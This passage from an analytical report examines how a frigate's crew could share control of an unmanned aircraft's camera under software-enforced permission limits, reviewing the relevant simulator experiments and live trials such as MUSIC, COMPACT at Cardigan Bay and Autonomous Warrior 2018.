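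Suppose the camera turns away from the fast boat for 12 seconds, during which the boat travels 180 metres. If the boat held its course, the payload operator can look 180 metres ahead of its last known position and will probably find it. If it turned, it could be anywhere in a circle 360 metres across, more than three times the width of the picture.

After 30 seconds the circle is 900 metres across. The payload operator can zoom out to about 17 degrees to see all of it, but on a screen 1,920 pixels wide, a 6-metre boat seen from the side then shrinks from about 110 pixels to 13. The payload operator may see several boats of that size and be unable to tell which one the camera was following.

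A wider view makes the loan much safer. At 10 degrees the picture is about 525 metres wide, and a boat that started at the centre would still be in it when the camera returned after 12 seconds. A more permissive rule could therefore allow interruptions whenever the target's speed and the field of view make it likely that the target will still be in the picture when the camera returns. That rule would need a reliable estimate of the target's speed, and a boat can accelerate while the camera is pointed elsewhere.

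After finding the boat again, the payload operator still won't know what happened during those 12 seconds. The crew could have thrown a package overboard. The same applies to a stationary target, such as a door that somebody might open.

### When the camera steers the aircraft

The calculation above assumes that the aircraft continues on its route while the camera turns. Some aircraft can instead follow the camera, which is probably what happens in the "Slave to Sensor" flight mode. NATO's draft elsewhere mentions a "Fly-By-Sensor" mode, perhaps the same one, in which the aircraft updates where it circles and in what pattern.

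Commercial autopilots offer a similar function. Embention's *Fly-by-camera, automatic flight with UAS*, a page from an autopilot manufacturer, describes a system that calculates the target's position and adjusts the route to suit. A fixed-wing aircraft can fly slowly over the target while the camera stays on it, or keep to a preset route and only turn the camera. A helicopter or multirotor can follow the target, or hover and turn the camera. The same command from the watchkeeper could therefore turn only the camera or move the whole aircraft.

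In ten seconds, an aircraft flying at 30 metres per second and banked at 30 degrees turns through more than 100 degrees and could leave its reserved airspace.

The aircraft reports its flight mode, so the policy manager can check it before lending the camera. The rule should list the modes in which a loan is safe, in this case following waypoints and circling a fixed point, and refuse it in all others. A rule that banned only "Slave to Sensor" would miss a manufacturer's own version of that mode, because NATO reserves more than 200 mode numbers for vehicle-specific functions. The policy manager also has to keep checking during the loan, in case the pilot changes mode.

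### A laser in the same turret

In NATO's draft, the same message can fire the laser and set whether the camera holds an angle, stays on a position or tracks a target. The watchkeeper may need that message to keep the camera on a contact, so blocking it entirely could make the permission to turn the camera useless.

The policy manager could inspect each field and remove any laser command. A simpler design would give the watchkeeper only a "look at this contact" button and have the policy manager write the message without the laser fields. Engineers would then have much less to check. The draft requires a safety interlock to stop an operator from accidentally releasing a payload, but that wording covers objects that leave the aircraft, such as weapons and buoys, not a laser beam.

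A watchkeeper who cannot fire the laser can still move its beam by turning the turret. If the payload operator is marking a target for a missile, the missile may follow the laser spot to wherever the watchkeeper points the camera. The "laser off" precondition is there to prevent this, and no request from a watchkeeper should be able to override it.

### A camera needed for landing

On an aircraft without a separate camera for the pilot, letting the watchkeeper turn the camera for ten seconds during an approach could leave the pilot looking at a trawler. The pilot can take the camera back immediately after noticing the problem, but must then wait for the turret to turn and work out where the aircraft has gone.

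A pilot may need the turret to stay still even when they don't need the picture. NATO's draft includes a command to stow the camera, and states that software uses information about the payload to identify flight safety problems, "particularly during takeoff and landing". For instance, a turret that hangs below the aircraft could strike the deck if a watchkeeper's request brought it out of its stowed position. The five-minute margin in the table gives the pilot time to stow the camera without competing requests. The right margin would depend on how long the aircraft takes to land and how often it has to repeat a failed approach.

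### Deciding which arrangement to use

The expected benefit of letting the watchkeeper turn the camera without asking is the value of looking sooner, multiplied by how often the delay would matter. The expected harm is the harm from a wrong slew, multiplied by how often one happens.

Suppose that over several weeks watchkeepers make 100 requests to turn the camera, and going through the payload operator takes 40 seconds each time. The delay matters in 5 cases, and each late look does 10 points of harm on some agreed scale, for a total of 50. Giving watchkeepers immediate access to the camera leads to 2 harmful turns at 20 points each, for a total of 40, so immediate access is slightly better.

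If payload operators often track targets by hand and the software doesn't detect this, there might be 10 harmful slews, raising the total harm to 200 points. Asking first would then be much better. In this example, improving the software's check for a busy camera would help more than shortening the loan from ten seconds to eight. The points are arbitrary, but officers may find it easier to agree on a ratio. If they think a harmful slew is twice as bad as a late look, immediate access must produce more than two useful looks for each harmful slew to be better than asking first.

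This kind of calculation works poorly for rare disasters, where an absolute ban is more sensible. Nobody is likely to have a good estimate of how often a watchkeeper would move a laser while a missile was following it, and a small error in that estimate could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

A navy could choose among four arrangements for the ordinary cases. The times below are also illustrative.

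| Arrangement | How it works | Time until the watchkeeper sees the contact | Distance a boat covers at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed denial | Watchkeeper describes the contact and the payload operator finds it | 40 seconds | 600 m |
| Grant on request | Payload operator approves or refuses each loan | 8 seconds | 120 m |
| Timed grant | Software lends the camera if the preconditions hold | 2 seconds | 30 m |
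| Emergency access | Watchkeeper overrides a refusal and somebody reviews it later | 4 seconds | 60 m |

Fixed denial is best when the camera is nearly always doing work that nobody should interrupt, or when the software can't reliably separate camera control from laser control. It also makes sense if the payload operator sits at the next console and can find most contacts in ten seconds. A timed grant would then save little time, and the watchkeeper could keep watching the radar.

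A timed grant is best when the camera spends much of its time scanning, the watchkeeper needs only short looks, and the software can reliably detect when the camera is busy. It also spares the payload operator from answering questions. However, the operator's picture will sometimes move without much warning, and the operator may start pressing the "busy" switch at the beginning of every watch to prevent this.

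Grant on request is better when only a person can judge whether the camera is free, since software can't easily tell a camera deliberately held on one spot from an idle one. But the payload operator may not answer. If silence means refusal, a busy operator can block an urgent look without meaning to, and if it means consent, as in command by negation, the arrangement becomes a timed grant with a delay. Silence should probably mean refusal whenever the camera is tracking.

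Emergency access is for cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rule, or where a refusal would be worse than almost any slew. A fast boat might be heading for the frigate while the payload operator tracks something less important and doesn't respond. Hospitals have a similar system, often called "break-glass" access, that lets doctors open restricted patient records in an emergency. A hospital can discipline a doctor who looked without good reason, but a review on the frigate can't recover a lost target, so the override should lift only the ban on interrupting tracking and leave the limits on the laser, flight mode and landing in place. If watchkeepers use it every day, either the ordinary rule is too strict or nobody is taking the reviews seriously.

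These arrangements can be combined. For the frigate in this example, the best choices seem to be a timed grant while the camera is scanning, a grant on request while it is tracking, emergency access for an immediate threat to the ship, and fixed denial for the route and laser. A drawback of combining them is that watchkeepers must remember which rule applies or rely on the console to display it.

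Real figures from the log could replace some of the invented numbers. The log would record how often the policy manager refused a request, how long the watchkeeper then waited, and how often payload operators lost a target after a loan. It would omit requests that watchkeepers never made because they expected a refusal, so estimates based on it would tend to understate the drawbacks of a strict rule.

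## Simulator experiments on roles, authority and workload

The frigate example used invented figures for how often a watchkeeper's quick look would help and how often it would make the payload operator lose a target. Researchers could get real figures from an experiment that puts the same crews in the same simulated operations room, keeps the aircraft and software unchanged, and varies only whether the watchkeeper may turn the camera without asking. They would count late looks and lost targets under each rule and measure everyone's workload.

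Simulator experiments rarely test permission limits. Most vary how much of the work is automated while one operator keeps authority over every vehicle, so their results apply to such limits only indirectly. A few change how people divide the work, but they usually change something else at the same time.

Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration after a task. They also measure situation awareness, which is how well someone perceives and understands what is happening and can predict what will happen next.

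### Supervising a teammate or sharing the roles

An American experiment completed in 2019 came fairly close to testing the division of authority. Twenty-four participants, each paired with either a human or a software teammate, used several unmanned vehicles to defend a simulated base. The participant supervised the teammate in the operator-driven arrangement, while in the role-driven arrangement the two worked as a team and divided the tasks by role. Each participant completed four 30-minute trials, using both arrangements in a simpler and a more complex mission.

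The role-driven teams did better on every measure of team performance and had less workload. Teams with a software teammate performed about as well as all-human teams. The human pairs communicated more, and participants rated human teammates higher for trust and reliability.

The comparison between the two arrangements is more convincing than the comparison between human and software teammates. Each participant worked under both arrangements, so a participant's skill affected the scores for both. But one group worked with human teammates and another with software teammates, and with only 24 participants, a real difference between the groups could easily go unnoticed.

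The result favours deciding in advance who does what on a ship. A supervisor who hands out each task spends time doing so, and the teammate may have to wait. But the experiment changed both the division of tasks and the relationship between the teammates, so it can't show which change helped. A navy could also assign a role without forbidding everyone else to perform it, for example by making the camera the payload operator's job but letting the watchkeeper borrow it.

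An operations room has many more people than these teams of two, so their tasks have more chances to conflict. Gao, Cummings and Solovey (2015), who studied several operators sharing several kinds of vehicle, describe a balance between giving team members enough freedom to react on their own and restricting them enough to stop them working against each other.

### Who allocates vehicles across a force

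In January and February 2022, the MAPLE team ran an experiment on allocating vehicles across a force. It dealt directly with human authority, but at a level several steps above turning a camera. The team held a workshop on planning, then ran simulated missions with two operations rooms and a separate exercise control team. The missions covered the defence of a carrier group, the protection of critical infrastructure, and freedom of access operations.

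Besides the hypothesis that allocating vehicles with existing systems would overload the officer in tactical command, McIntyre and colleagues tested two others:

- The commanders for air, surface and submarine warfare could share the vehicles among themselves using existing systems, with no increase in workload.
- Software based on MAPLE could support the coordination of unmanned vehicles without causing extra conflicts with crewed aircraft and vessels or extra work for the existing coordinators.

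The workshop produced ideas but settled none of the three questions. Some of the early simulated missions had problems, although the team completed the later ones. McIntyre and colleagues report reaching conclusions about allocating vehicles and coordinating their use in tactical operations, but they don't state them in their account of the experiment. So, at least publicly, it remained undecided who should have the job.

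Even clear answers might not have settled who should allocate the vehicles, because none of the hypotheses directly compares one allocator with another. The officer in tactical command could be overloaded and still allocate the vehicles better than three commanders bargaining with each other. "No increase in workload" is also a demanding standard for people taking on a new duty. A more useful test would give the same missions to a single officer, to the three commanders and to a dedicated coordinator, then compare how quickly each sent the right vehicle and how often they had to change their minds.

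The team had trouble finding experienced operations room personnel, and suggested recruiting young officers, students on the principal warfare officer course, reservists or recently retired sailors. It also wanted more rehearsal time and more credible tactics for using unmanned vehicles across a force. Without established tactics, a poor result might mean that the wrong person had authority, or only that nobody had yet worked out how to use that authority sensibly.

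The next experiments were to examine which tasks should go to which roles, and to compare operations rooms that distribute tasks among people with ones that centralise them. The team also considered extending its simulation to include the handover of vehicles between ships. These experiments would come closer to testing permission limits, provided the software stayed the same in each arrangement.

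### Swapping tasks during a mission

Fixed roles can leave one person overloaded while another has little to do. *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams* (Mullins and Fiore, 2025) reports an American experiment in which soldiers could swap tasks. There were two teams of 14 soldiers, and each team fought ten simulated missions over five days. Each team had two squads, each with one crewed combat vehicle and two robotic ones. In each squad, three soldiers drove, three operated the guns and one commanded, and they kept these roles throughout.

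In half the missions, software alerted the teams when swapping tasks or calling a pre-set manoeuvre might help. The teams also had a tool for reallocating tasks. For example, a soldier driving a robotic vehicle could switch to keeping watch for another vehicle.

Mullins and Fiore combined performance and workload into a single score:

efficiency = *z*(performance) − *z*(workload)

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations above or below the average. Performance was based on how long the whole team took to finish the mission, and workload on each soldier's answers to the NASA questionnaire. A soldier with average workload in a team that performed one standard deviation better than average would score 1. If the soldier's workload was also one standard deviation above average, the score would be 0.

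Average scores were higher with the software, rising from −0.70 to 0.00 in the team whose members knew each other less well and from −0.27 to −0.07 in the other. Drivers and gunners improved by similar amounts, while commanders improved much less. Mullins and Fiore had expected smaller benefits for roles with fewer chances to multitask or pass work to others.

This is some evidence for letting people cross role boundaries when there is a good reason. It fits reasonably well with the base-defence experiment, because the soldiers there kept their normal roles and swapped only by exception. The frigate's timed grant is a similar exception.

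However, the software gave the soldiers both alerts and the ability to swap, and either could have produced the benefit. A third group with the swapping tool but no alerts would have helped to separate the two effects. The statistics are also weaker than one might expect from 28 participants, because the soldiers in a team shared one completion time per mission, so the performance data came from only 20 missions. There was only one team of each kind, so the larger gain in the less familiar team could have come from some other difference between the two.

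Completion time is a doubtful measure for judging permission limits, because a team can finish faster by checking less carefully before it fires. A navy would want to know how often someone took over the wrong vehicle or interrupted a colleague.

### One operator and four armed aircraft

Some simulator studies have no human teammate. In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), one person managed four highly autonomous aircraft attacking targets on a schedule. The operator could control every aircraft throughout, and the experiment varied only how much help the software gave.

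| Level of support | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed each aircraft's schedule in a table | Armed, fired and changed plans |
| Passive | Showed the schedule as a coloured timeline | The same |
| Active | Also highlighted busy periods and suggested delaying particular targets | The same, and decided whether to follow the suggestions |
| Super active | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired automatically unless the operator objected | Changed plans and vetoed mistakes |

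At the last level, called management by exception, a box on the screen gave up to 30 seconds' notice of each automatic arming or firing, and the operator could veto the action during the countdown. This level resembles level 4 of the PACT scale for pilots.

Twelve people took part, three at each level of support. Nine were cadets or serving US Air Force officers, and none had operated any unmanned aircraft other than hobby models. After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each completed two half-hour missions with 19 targets. One mission had 7 events that required a change of plan, such as a new threat or target, and the other had 13.

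In the busier mission, management by exception scored significantly better than the active level, but not significantly better than the manual or passive levels. It also had the shortest total waiting time (the time when at least one aircraft needed attention and wasn't getting it), though its advantage over the passive and active levels fell just short of statistical significance.

Aircraft waited mostly because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed attention, which accounted for 63% of waiting time in the easier mission and 72% in the harder one. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the need to stay aware of events will limit how many vehicles one person can supervise. A second person with permission to act might catch some of what the first misses, but the experiment did not test this.

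Operators performed worst on several measures at the active level, even though it gave them more help than the manual and passive levels. Operators could ask for a target's deadline to be moved, and those at the active level asked most often. Many kept asking for the same delay while their other aircraft waited. Approval was very unlikely unless they asked several minutes in advance, but they often kept asking until the last moment.

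The frigate could have a similar problem if the watchkeeper has to request the camera each time they want to borrow it. They may keep pressing the button because the next request might succeed, when it would be better to return to the radar. A refusal message with the reason and a time to try again should reduce this, but the experiment did not include such a message.

Aircraft destroyed targets that commanders had already removed from the list only eight times in the whole experiment, seven of them in the busier mission. Mitchell and colleagues call these mistakes catastrophic and say in their summary that management by exception had more of them, but the difference between the levels was far from significant. If the level of support made no difference, chance would produce differences at least this large about 88% of the time (*p* = 0.878). The manual level also seemed to have more of these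 mistakes than the passive and active levels.

When a target came off the target list, the operator got a red message and a sound, but an aircraft might already be on its way. Under management by exception, the software would fire unless the operator matched the message to the right aircraft and vetoed the shot in time. A policy manager with an up-to-date target list could block the shot whether a person or the software ordered it. This would probably work better than making the operator approve every shot, as long as the cancellation reached the software in a form it could use.

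Earlier research favoured a different arrangement. In an experiment by Heath Ruff and others, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, operators did better when the machine waited for their consent than when it acted unless they vetoed it. The later experiment had only three people per level, far too few to overturn that result. Together, the two experiments suggest that the best level depends on the task and the display, and perhaps on what can go wrong for the operator.

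### Who may change the level of autonomy

Some experiments have varied who has permission to change the level of autonomy, which makes them more relevant to permission limits than experiments with fixed levels.

In the Netherlands, Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft (2009) were concerned that a small warship crew could be overwhelmed at busy times, or know too little about the situation after a quiet period to step in when needed. Their paper, *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System*, proposed working agreements that set upper and lower bounds on automation in advance. The machine could then change its share of the work within the limits people had accepted.

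For instance, a crew might agree to let the machine identify airliners on published routes by itself, but only suggest identities for aircraft that leave those routes. If the operator became busy, the machine could take over more of the airliners, but it could not start declaring other aircraft hostile, however busy the operator was. This agreement sets a permission limit on the machine, and the crew can discuss and practise it before the watch begins.

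*Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, by de Greef and Arciszewski, examines what should make the machine take on more work. They had evaluated possible triggers in an earlier paper, which describes items of information competing for the attention of a ship's crew and the hope that shifting work over time will prevent overload without reducing awareness. A poorly chosen trigger could do the opposite, for example by taking a task away just as the operator has begun to understand it.

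*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, from the same line of research, evaluated adaptive automation in a realistic command setting, whereas most earlier experiments had taken place in laboratories. The Dutch work changed how work was divided between crew and machine. Whether a surface picture compiler may use the payload operator's camera is a separate question, but the idea of agreed bounds could apply to both.

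MAPLE's fourth phase also included simulator experiments on autonomy. Smith and Biggs report that the team varied the number of vehicles, the level of autonomy, and whether the operator had permission to change that level or the machine changed it. The team compared a high level of autonomy with one that experts considered realistic, and measured situation awareness and workload.

Overall performance did not differ significantly between the high and realistic levels of autonomy. Smith and Biggs thought this was partly because operators were more familiar and comfortable with less autonomous systems. They also found problems with the interface. Operators with more practice or a better interface might therefore have benefited from the extra autonomy. Smith and Biggs were still analysing the experiment when they reported this result in 2019.

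Once established, a team of four could operate more than 20 vehicles, or at least five per person on average. Some of these vehicles were in transit and needed little supervision. Smith and Biggs reasonably consider this realistic, because a ship's vehicles would rarely all need attention at once. But the figure doesn't mean that one person could handle five separate searches at the same time. Workload and performance changed significantly when the mission became more complex or conditions such as the weather made the automation less effective.

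Operators coped better with these variations when the level of autonomy could change. They preferred to change it themselves and wanted to understand what the software was doing. They would therefore probably resist a machine that changes the level by itself, but people don't always perform best with the arrangement they like.

Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, compared two ways of controlling the level of automation for the US Air Force. Participants supervised several simulated aircraft and analysed images from them. In some trials, the software changed the level of automation for image analysis based on the participant's performance. In others, the participant could change it at any time.

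Participants were slightly better at noticing changes elsewhere on the display when they controlled the level of automation, perhaps because choosing it kept them alert. They also took slightly longer to analyse the images, which fits the extra work of managing the automation. For the frigate, this suggests a modest trade-off between speed and awareness, which isn't enough to favour either arrangement.

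More extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level, at which the machine acted unless they vetoed its recommendation, while less extraverted ones chose a level that required their consent. If a ship lets operators set the level freely, a change of watch could change whether the machine acts when the operator doesn't respond, because the new operator may have a different personality. A navy could limit the operator's choice, much as the Dutch agreements limit the machine's.

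In other experiments in the same series, participants did better when the software adjusted the level to their performance than when the level stayed fixed. In a later experiment with 24 participants, one group got changes based on performance and the other got changes on a timetable, but the two groups did not differ significantly. The benefit may come partly from any change that renews a person's attention. However, the performance-based group also had significantly more changes, so the groups differed in more than how the changes were triggered.

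### Mixed levels, missed errors and changing views

An operator may use a highly automated tool for one task and work largely by hand on the next. Ruff and Calhoun report experiments in which participants assigned tasks to aircraft and then planned new routes for them. Participants completed both jobs faster when both had similar levels of automation. When the workload rose, mixed levels led to mode errors, in which people acted on a wrong belief about what the automation was doing.

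These experiments varied only machine autonomy, but people could make similar mistakes about permissions. A watchkeeper on the frigate who doesn't notice that the camera has gone from scanning to tracking may think the console has failed, or may wait for a picture that isn't coming. Setting each permission at its theoretically best level could therefore work less well than using a few simple rules throughout.

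More automation also made some errors harder to catch. After a run of correct routes, participants using the highly automated planner sometimes missed a bad one. In another experiment, participants took longer with high automation because they checked advice they knew could be wrong. An approval step can thus fail because people stop checking, or slow the task because they check everything. Counting approvals won't show which is happening, so an experimenter has to plant errors and see whether people find them.

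One Air Force experiment, more directly relevant to the frigate, had participants switch from one aircraft's camera to another's. The display either changed instantly or showed a transition in which the viewpoint rose above the first aircraft, moved to a wide view around the second and descended into its camera picture. The automatic transition took about 7.5 seconds. In a partly automatic version, participants could look around from the higher position before starting the descent.

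The transition helped participants decide where to move the new camera, and the results favoured letting them control the wide view. A payload operator who gets the camera back after a loan might also benefit from seeing the surrounding area first. However, adding 7.5 seconds to a loan of about 12 seconds would lengthen the interruption by more than half. The operator is also returning to a familiar scene, so a marker on the last known target might work as well in much less time.

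### Nineteen flights in New York

Watching people do their normal work can avoid some of the artificiality of a simulator. *Human Machine Autonomy in Medical and Humanitarian Logistics* (2025) reports on real delivery flights between hospitals, cancer centres and test ranges in upstate New York. The researchers observed 16 flights within the pilot's sight, which they treated as lower autonomy, and 3 beyond it, which they treated as higher autonomy. The same two pilots, aged 41 and 43, flew all of them.

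On all three of the more autonomous flights, observers rated the pilots' awareness as highly effective, slightly better than on the others, but the pilots' average score for keeping the aircraft on its track was about 5% lower. The researchers found no support for their hypotheses that autonomy would improve operators' performance or awareness. They calculated a statistical power of 19% to 61% for the measures of operator performance, so the study would often miss a real difference.

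The aircraft's measured deviation was about 71% lower with more autonomy, but this may largely reflect the shape of the flights rather than their accuracy. The researchers measured deviation by how much the aircraft's direction varied. The more autonomous flights followed straight lines, while the others flew large loops, which require changes of direction however well the aircraft keeps to its route.

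The study did not vary the pilots' permissions or who else could take control. It shows that a single cause is hard to isolate in real flying, where the route, the wind and the legal rules may all change with the level of autonomy. In a simulator, the researchers could have flown the same route in the same wind at both levels.

### Real danger, quiet watches and rare mistakes

Simulators let researchers compare rules under matched conditions and try things that would be reckless at sea. They can let a watchkeeper take control of the camera during a landing, or fail the data link halfway through a loan, then repeat the same event with another crew. They can also find confusing displays before a navy pays to install them. Operators who cannot tell who controls the camera in a calm simulator session are unlikely to do better on a ship under attack.

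A simulator can't easily reproduce the consequences of a mistake. In the experiment with four armed aircraft, participants lost points for destroying the wrong target, and the best performer won $50. People who fear killing someone may check more carefully, or freeze. They may also refuse to lend a camera they would have lent in an experiment.

Most sessions are also short and busy. A half-hour session with 13 changes of plan tests how operators handle overload, but they may have nothing to do for much of a real watch. The researchers in New York cite earlier work in which operators' awareness fell as they tired mentally during long missions with few breaks. A permission limit that works for alert volunteers could fail near the end of a night watch if a tired payload operator forgets to press "busy" or the watchkeeper doesn't notice that the camera has gone back.

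Small samples are most of a problem when the mistakes being studied are rare. Suppose the frigate's timed grant produces 2 harmful slews per 100 requests and a looser rule produces 4. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 1,100 requests under each rule. If a half-hour session produced ten requests, that would take about 110 sessions for each rule, and somewhat more if some crews were much more careful than others.

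The numbers are worse for the laser, because even 300 simulated loans without an accident could not rule out, at 95% confidence, an accident rate as high as 1 in 100. No navy would accept that rate for moving a laser while a missile is following it. A simulator can still help show whether crews understand the ban and whether the software enforces it.

Quiet watches are easier to study than real danger. Researchers could seat a watchkeeper at a simulated console for a full watch, send only two or three contacts that need a closer look, and see how the watchkeeper handles the last one. Such an experiment would occupy a crew for hours and yield very little data per person, which probably helps explain why short, busy sessions are more common.

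## Live trials, workshops and what crews reported

A live trial can expose faults that nobody thought to put in a simulator, because it often connects equipment from several manufacturers for the first time, over real radio links and in real weather. But live trials are expensive, so few people take part. The organisers usually want to show that a system works, and they seldom fly the same mission twice under different permission rules.

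### Soldiers borrowing an aircraft's camera

The US Army tried something close to the frigate's camera loan in September 2011, at a Utah exercise called MUSIC (Manned-Unmanned Systems Integration Capability). Soldiers on the ground used a portable terminal, the One System Remote Video Terminal, to watch video from aircraft overhead. For the exercise, the Army added a data link that also carried commands back to the aircraft. Defense One's *Unmanned, manned aircraft harmonize at Army demo* (2011) reports that, in a first for the event, ground operators could take control of an aircraft's sensors and point them where they wanted to look. The two-way link raised the terminal from level 2 to level 3 on NATO's scale.

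The clearest example used Triclops, a three-sensor version of the Army's large Gray Eagle surveillance aircraft. Lopez (2011) reports in *Exercise integrates manned, unmanned aircraft* that one sensor took commands from a video terminal, another from a small control station that soldiers normally use for hand-launched drones, and the third from the aircraft's primary control station.

Three people could therefore look at three different things without taking a camera from each other. The demonstration is good evidence that one aircraft can accept payload commands from several stations, but it didn't involve the frigate's problem of two people wanting the same camera. Carrying more cameras solves that problem if the aircraft is big enough and the radio link can carry the extra video. But the cameras still share one aircraft, so if a soldier wants to see behind a hill while the crew wants to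 watch a road, somebody has to decide where it goes.

The terminal also had a "point-at-me" function that let a soldier in a convoy under attack turn the camera towards the terminal's position. This permission is narrower than free steering and easier to justify, since the soldier needs no skill with the camera and the software already has the terminal's position. Using it could still do harm if the camera had been watching the road ahead, where more attackers were waiting. Two soldiers might also press the button at the same time, and Lopez does not mention a rule for deciding between them.

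*MUSIC integrates unmanned, manned aircraft*, from the American military's media service, DVIDS, describes an operator who can steer the payload in any direction. This describes what the equipment allows, and a unit could have set tighter limits in its orders.

Helicopter crews also took part. The U.S. Army's *Army plans large manned-unmanned demo* (2010) announced that Apache pilots would control a nearby unmanned aircraft's payload from the cockpit, which it called "level-4" interoperability. If the Army was using the older version of NATO's scale, the pilots might also have been able to change the unmanned aircraft's course. Lopez mentions only that the newest Apache could control the Gray Eagle, which doesn't settle the question.

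Most of the evidence on how well this worked comes from the officials responsible for it. Tim Owings, deputy project manager for the Army's unmanned aircraft, called the exchange of video "flawless". Ed Gozdur, another deputy project manager, said the event was the first time the equipment had come together "in a scripted exercise". In such an exercise, the crew knows in advance when somebody will ask for the camera. According to AIN's *U.S. Army Explores Manned-unmanned Air System Integration* (2011), one company, AAI, was the contractor for both the truck-mounted control station and the video terminal. Some of the exchanges were therefore between products from the same supplier, which should be easier to make work.

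Owings said the deadline helped engineers close gaps in two and a half months that might otherwise have taken a year or more, which is a good reason to hold demonstrations. But Lopez gives no figures on how long soldiers waited for a camera or how often a crew refused, and does not say whether anyone lost a target after a loan.

### COMPACT at Cardigan Bay

In 2017, British researchers tested COMPACT, the policy manager that checks automated plans against a hierarchy of rules, at Cardigan Bay in Wales. Three military participants took part in three scenarios, with one assessed run each, and the researchers scored the results by station. With so few people and runs, a station's score depends heavily on who operated it.

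COMPACT restricted the automation as its designers intended, but nobody had arranged to tell the operator this clearly, and the operator judged the automation poor.

A map doesn't show whether software is forbidden to take a short route or unable to find one. If the frigate's aircraft flew the long way round the helicopter's airspace without explanation, the pilot might conclude that the route planner was bad and start planning by hand, even though the restriction was correct and the planner worked.

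This also makes the operator's rating hard to interpret, because it covers the planner, the rules and the display together. A sponsor who saw only the score might pay for a better planner when a line of text on the console explaining the route would have been enough. To separate the effect of the planner from that of the explanation, researchers could show some operators a route with the explanation and others the same route without it, but this would take many more runs than this trial had.

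A console can't explain every check, because a policy manager runs checks constantly and most have no effect. It could show only the rules that changed the plan and, as with a refused command, who can lift them.

*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022), an Australian defence analysis of a command system that includes COMPACT, uses a hypothetical case to show why the last item matters. An operator urgently needs an aircraft over a distant area and sees a direct route that briefly crosses civilian airspace. Air traffic control has no objection, but COMPACT blocks the route. The operator suspects that the airspace is the reason but can't look up the rule, and the person who runs COMPACT doesn't answer. The operator accepts a longer route, and the aircraft arrives after the mission has ended.

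An explanation alone would have informed this operator but not reduced the delay. The operator also needed either someone with authority to lift the rule or a way to enter air traffic control's approval so COMPACT could take it into account. The second option seems better where possible, because the rule would stay in force and the operator would not need permission to override it.

One run at Cardigan Bay exposed a more dangerous fault when a badly formed message let an aircraft enter airspace it was not authorised to use. A policy manager should treat any message it can't interpret as a refusal, but some faulty messages look valid. A second check, independent of the message that ordered the flight, could compare the aircraft's reported position with the airspace boundary and warn the pilot before the aircraft crosses it.

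Dstl has described COMPACT as a tool that "enables the safe operation of autonomous systems" among manned and unmanned craft, which is a fair statement of its purpose. One incursion in so few runs is not enough to estimate how often such failures would happen, but it shows that the software around a policy manager needs testing as thoroughly as the rules inside it.

In another run, the commander used the sensor feeds but not sensor control. Perhaps the picture was already good enough, or asking the operator was quicker than taking over the camera. The commander may also have been too busy or unfamiliar with the controls. If the picture was good enough, a navy could give commanders the video without training them to steer the camera. If the controls were the problem, removing permission to use them would only hide the console's poor design.

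A single run isn't enough to show which of these explanations is right, though asking the commander afterwards might have helped. A permission that goes unused for months could still be worth keeping for an emergency. But an out-of-practice commander is most likely to use the controls badly in an emergency, so a navy that keeps the permission should make people practise using it.

### Naval officers at a MAPLE workshop

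Naval officers and specialists at a MAPLE workshop scored the issues that commanding unmanned vehicles would raise. They gave the top scores to not knowing which roles would command the vehicles and to being able to stop the vehicles at any time. The scores measure how important the participants thought each issue was, not how often something goes wrong. Still, the participants would have to use the system, and both concerns are well founded.

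A permission limit has to be attached to a specific post. Engineers can build separate controls for the camera and the route, but they can't set sensible defaults or design the training until the Navy decides whether the surface picture compiler or a new specialist will use them. In the meantime, they may give every console every function, intending to restrict access later. The 2022 experiment on allocating vehicles across a force suggests that this uncertainty still existed at the level of a whole group of ships.

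A stop command has to do different things on different vehicles. A small helicopter drone can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, so "stop" might mean circling at a safe height. A boat that cuts its engines will drift, perhaps into a shipping lane. An underwater vehicle may be out of contact for hours, during which nobody can stop it. Somebody has to choose and test a safe action for each type of vehicle, and operators have to know what their stop button will do.

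The watchkeeper's role does not include flight commands, so a stop button on the watchkeeper's console would have to send its command through the pilot's station or the ship's policy manager, which could accept the stop command and refuse all other flight commands.

For an unarmed aircraft on a routine search, it would be reasonable to let several people stop the task but only the pilot restart it, because an unnecessary stop usually wastes only a few minutes. The same rule would be riskier for an aircraft relaying messages between ships or helping to defend the ship, because a stop could leave others without help.

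### One operator and seventeen vehicles

The largest of these trials was Autonomous Warrior 2018, held at Jervis Bay in Australia that November. More than 100 scientists from five countries evaluated a research system called Allied IMPACT (AIM), which included COMPACT. Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018*, report that AIM let one operator manage 17 unmanned vehicles. Six were live, including aircraft, boats and ground vehicles, and 11 were simulated.

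The operator controls the vehicles by choosing a "play", such as inspecting a point or searching an area. AIM suggests a vehicle and a plan, which COMPACT checks against its rules, and the operator decides whether to accept. AIM also carries out some routine tasks without asking the operator. According to Gaetjens and colleagues, a human has still given permission for these tasks, because commanders approve the functions in advance as part of the system's design.

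The evaluation consisted of six live trials and seven simulated ones. The live trials covered smuggling, the protection of a unit and an attack on a base. An experienced AIM operator ran the system in these trials, and seven military specialists from Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States watched and rated it. The specialists operated the system themselves in the simulated trials, each of which lasted an hour and contained 35 tasks.

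| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average share of the mission completed | Over 92% |
| Response time to intruders | About 100 seconds |
| Response time to commanders' questions | About 69 seconds |
| Accuracy of answers to commanders | Over 95% |
| Specialists who saw "great value" in the concept | 6 of 7 |
| Specialists who thought it could reduce staffing | 6 of 7 |
| Specialists who thought it could speed up responses | 7 of 7 |

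These results are encouraging for an early system, especially since the specialists also rated their situational awareness as high. But no comparison group used ordinary controls, so it is hard to know whether 100 seconds is a good response time to an intruder. A boat moving at 15 metres per second covers 1.5 kilometres in that time. Operators kept their workload acceptable partly by dropping less valuable tasks, which is sensible but meant that one person under pressure decided which tasks could wait.

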